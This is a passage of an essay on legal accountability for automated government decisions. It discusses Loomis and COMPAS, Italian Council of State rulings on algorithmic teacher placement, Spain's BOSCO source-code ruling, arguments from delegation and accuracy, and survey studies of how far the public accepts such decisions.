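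The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the score had been one factor among several and had not replaced the judge's own assessment. But it forbade judges to let such scores determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required written warnings about the tool's secrecy, its reliance on group data and doubts about its treatment of minorities. The sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may be right, but his assurance is weak evidence, because participants in Green and Chen's experiments did not notice how a score had changed their decisions. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case, which is the insufficient review that Ponce Solé fears.

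Under a 2015 school reform, Italy's education ministry used a program to assign thousands of teachers to posts. Some teachers were sent hundreds of kilometres from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they had wanted, and the ministry could not explain why. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted that authorities may automate such work, but it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule that people must be able to know and judges must be able to review in full.

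The court went further in ruling 8472 of December 2019, finding no reason in principle to confine algorithms to rule-bound powers, contrary to Ponce Solé's view. But it set two minimum guarantees. People must be able to learn in advance how the system works and which criteria it applies, and the decision must be attributable to the body that holds the power, which must be able to check the logic and lawfulness of the result. The court added that a person must be able to confirm or reject the outcome, and that the system must not discriminate. Vendors could not rely on confidentiality, because they had accepted the need for transparency by supplying tools for the exercise of public power. Ruling 881 of February 2020 confirmed these principles.

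The Italian court held officials answerable for automated decisions without requiring them to make those decisions, which shows that who answers for a decision and who makes it are separate questions. Its test is stricter than the one in *Loomis*, because a public body may not use a system whose logic it cannot check, even if officials sign the results. Italy's 2025 law has since narrowed the use of AI, but the court's principles still matter for automation by ordinary programs.

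Spain's leading case concerns BOSCO, the ministry software that electricity suppliers use to check whether an applicant is a vulnerable consumer entitled to a discount on the bill. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, found that the software was rejecting eligible applicants. In 2018 Civio asked for the source code. Spain's transparency council granted access to the technical specification and test results but not to the code, and two courts upheld the refusal.

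The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), in which Spain's Supreme Court reversed the lower courts, sets out their reasoning. The National High Court agreed with the state's lawyer that the application was only a tool within a procedure that still ended in an administrative act. For the court, what mattered was whether that act was lawful. But an applicant who receives a refusal without reasons cannot tell whether it is lawful, and nobody can check the rule that produced it. The court also treated as conclusive a report on the security risks by the head of the unit that ran BOSCO for the ministry. Its judgment shows the first two of Ponce Solé's dangers, indifference and insufficient review.

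The Supreme Court ruled for the Civio foundation in September 2025. According to Civio's own account (2025), the court considered it important that BOSCO decides automatically and gives no reasons. It also stressed that one error has a "multiplier effect" and that no independent authority supervised such applications. Security and intellectual property can still limit access, but the state must show a specific risk and weigh it against the public interest. The court thought that open code might improve security, because outsiders can find weaknesses.

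The ruling concerned access to information, so it did not decide whether any refusal of the discount was unlawful, and it did not directly help people whom BOSCO had wrongly turned down. Source code is most useful when the rules are written by hand, as BOSCO's were. For a learned model, a court would also need the weights, the training data and the test results, and even then might not be able to tell why the system refused someone. Enforcement has been slow. Civio still did not have the code at the end of 2025, more than seven years after asking for it.

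Quintana Carretero, the judge who wrote the ruling, has since argued that courts need trained and vigilant judges who can form their own view of opaque algorithms. But in his 2026 draft, *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública*, he also describes generative AI as locating where the words of a question occur in its data. That is closer to how a search engine works than a language model, which generates text from patterns it learned in training. He also repeats the claim that only people can make abductive inferences. If one of Spain's best-informed judges on this subject still relies on such premises, Ponce Solé is right to ask for more training.

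### The case for delegating more

Opponents can reply that authorities have always delegated decisions they answer for. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal accepted that an official could requisition a food factory in the minister's name, because ministers cannot personally take every decision that statutes assign to them. The minister still answered to Parliament. Authorities also act on speed camera readings, even though no official could explain how the camera produced them. If a minister can answer for thousands of civil servants she has never met, it is not obvious why she cannot answer for a program.

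A minister can delegate work to a program, as she can to officials, but she remains answerable for it. By choosing a program, she loses a layer of people who can object. An official who thinks an order unlawful may refuse it, warn a superior or testify to an inquiry, as some did over Robodebt. A program will apply an unlawful rule to everyone until somebody changes it. An authority that replaces officials with software therefore needs someone else who can object, such as a lawyer who reads lost appeals and can take them straight to the minister.

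Coglianese argues, by contrast, that automation can make government more accountable. When thousands of officials carry out a national programme, each may drift from what the legislature wanted through laziness, self-interest or private opinions. The wide variation in US disability judges' grant rates shows how large this drift can be. An automated system applies the same instructions everywhere, and its few designers are easier to watch than thousands of officials. It is easier to hold someone to account for one rule than for many officials' private habits, but only if the public can read the rule. In BOSCO's case, the state fought for years to prevent that.

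Huergo Lora points out that human reasoning is not transparent either. But answerability requires an official to give reasons that others can test against the file, and to apply the same reasons in the next similar case, which she can do even if no one can see how she reached her decision. An authority can commit itself in the same way to the reasons it gives for a system's decisions, provided it has checked that the decisions were actually based on them.

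The most serious objection is that insisting on human judgment can reduce accuracy. Coglianese gives the example of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which adopted an algorithm to predict which veterans were at high risk of suicide because it did so better than experienced psychiatrists. Requiring psychiatrists to identify these veterans unaided could lead to more deaths. The bail judges who did worse than the algorithm are an example of the same problem on a smaller scale.

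This is a strong argument against human review of every prediction, but not against keeping an official answerable. The department can let the algorithm choose whom to call first and still have a named official answer for how often it misses someone, whether it works as well for women as for men, and what happens after the call. Keeping that official does not reduce accuracy, because she does not alter individual scores. Accuracy may even improve, since an official who must explain the misses has a reason to count them.

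### Whether people accept automated decisions

Some defenders of human involvement appeal to public acceptance, and survey experiments partially support them. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people in Germany about ways of setting the European Union's budget. Respondents tended to regard an automated system that decided alone as illegitimate. They rated the process and its results about as highly when politicians decided with the system as when politicians decided alone. However, they considered decisions by politicians alone the most democratic.

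Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) found a similar gap for courts, with people considering a human judge fairer than an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave an intelligible decision, and an AI judge that did both could seem as fair as a human who did not. The gap seemed to come more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from a belief that only a human can listen. If so, better systems could narrow it without any official taking part.

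Acceptance also depends on which officials people have in mind, because an official's presence does not reassure someone who expects unfair treatment from that official. In a 2021 study of traffic enforcement in the United States, Susan Miller and Lael Keiser found that Black respondents viewed automated cameras more favourably when the police force they would otherwise deal with had few Black officers.

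The most worrying finding for an authority comes from Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin (2022), who varied the type of decision, the safeguards and the errors in descriptions of public decisions. Adding a person to the process made an algorithm's decisions seem more legitimate, especially in important matters such as parole, policing and health care, even when the decisions were likely to contain significant errors. All of these experiments used imagined cases, and most respondents had probably never received such a decision themselves. But if real applicants react the same way, the benefits office could win their trust by adding a reviewer who corrects nothing, so their trust would not show that anyone was answering for the system.
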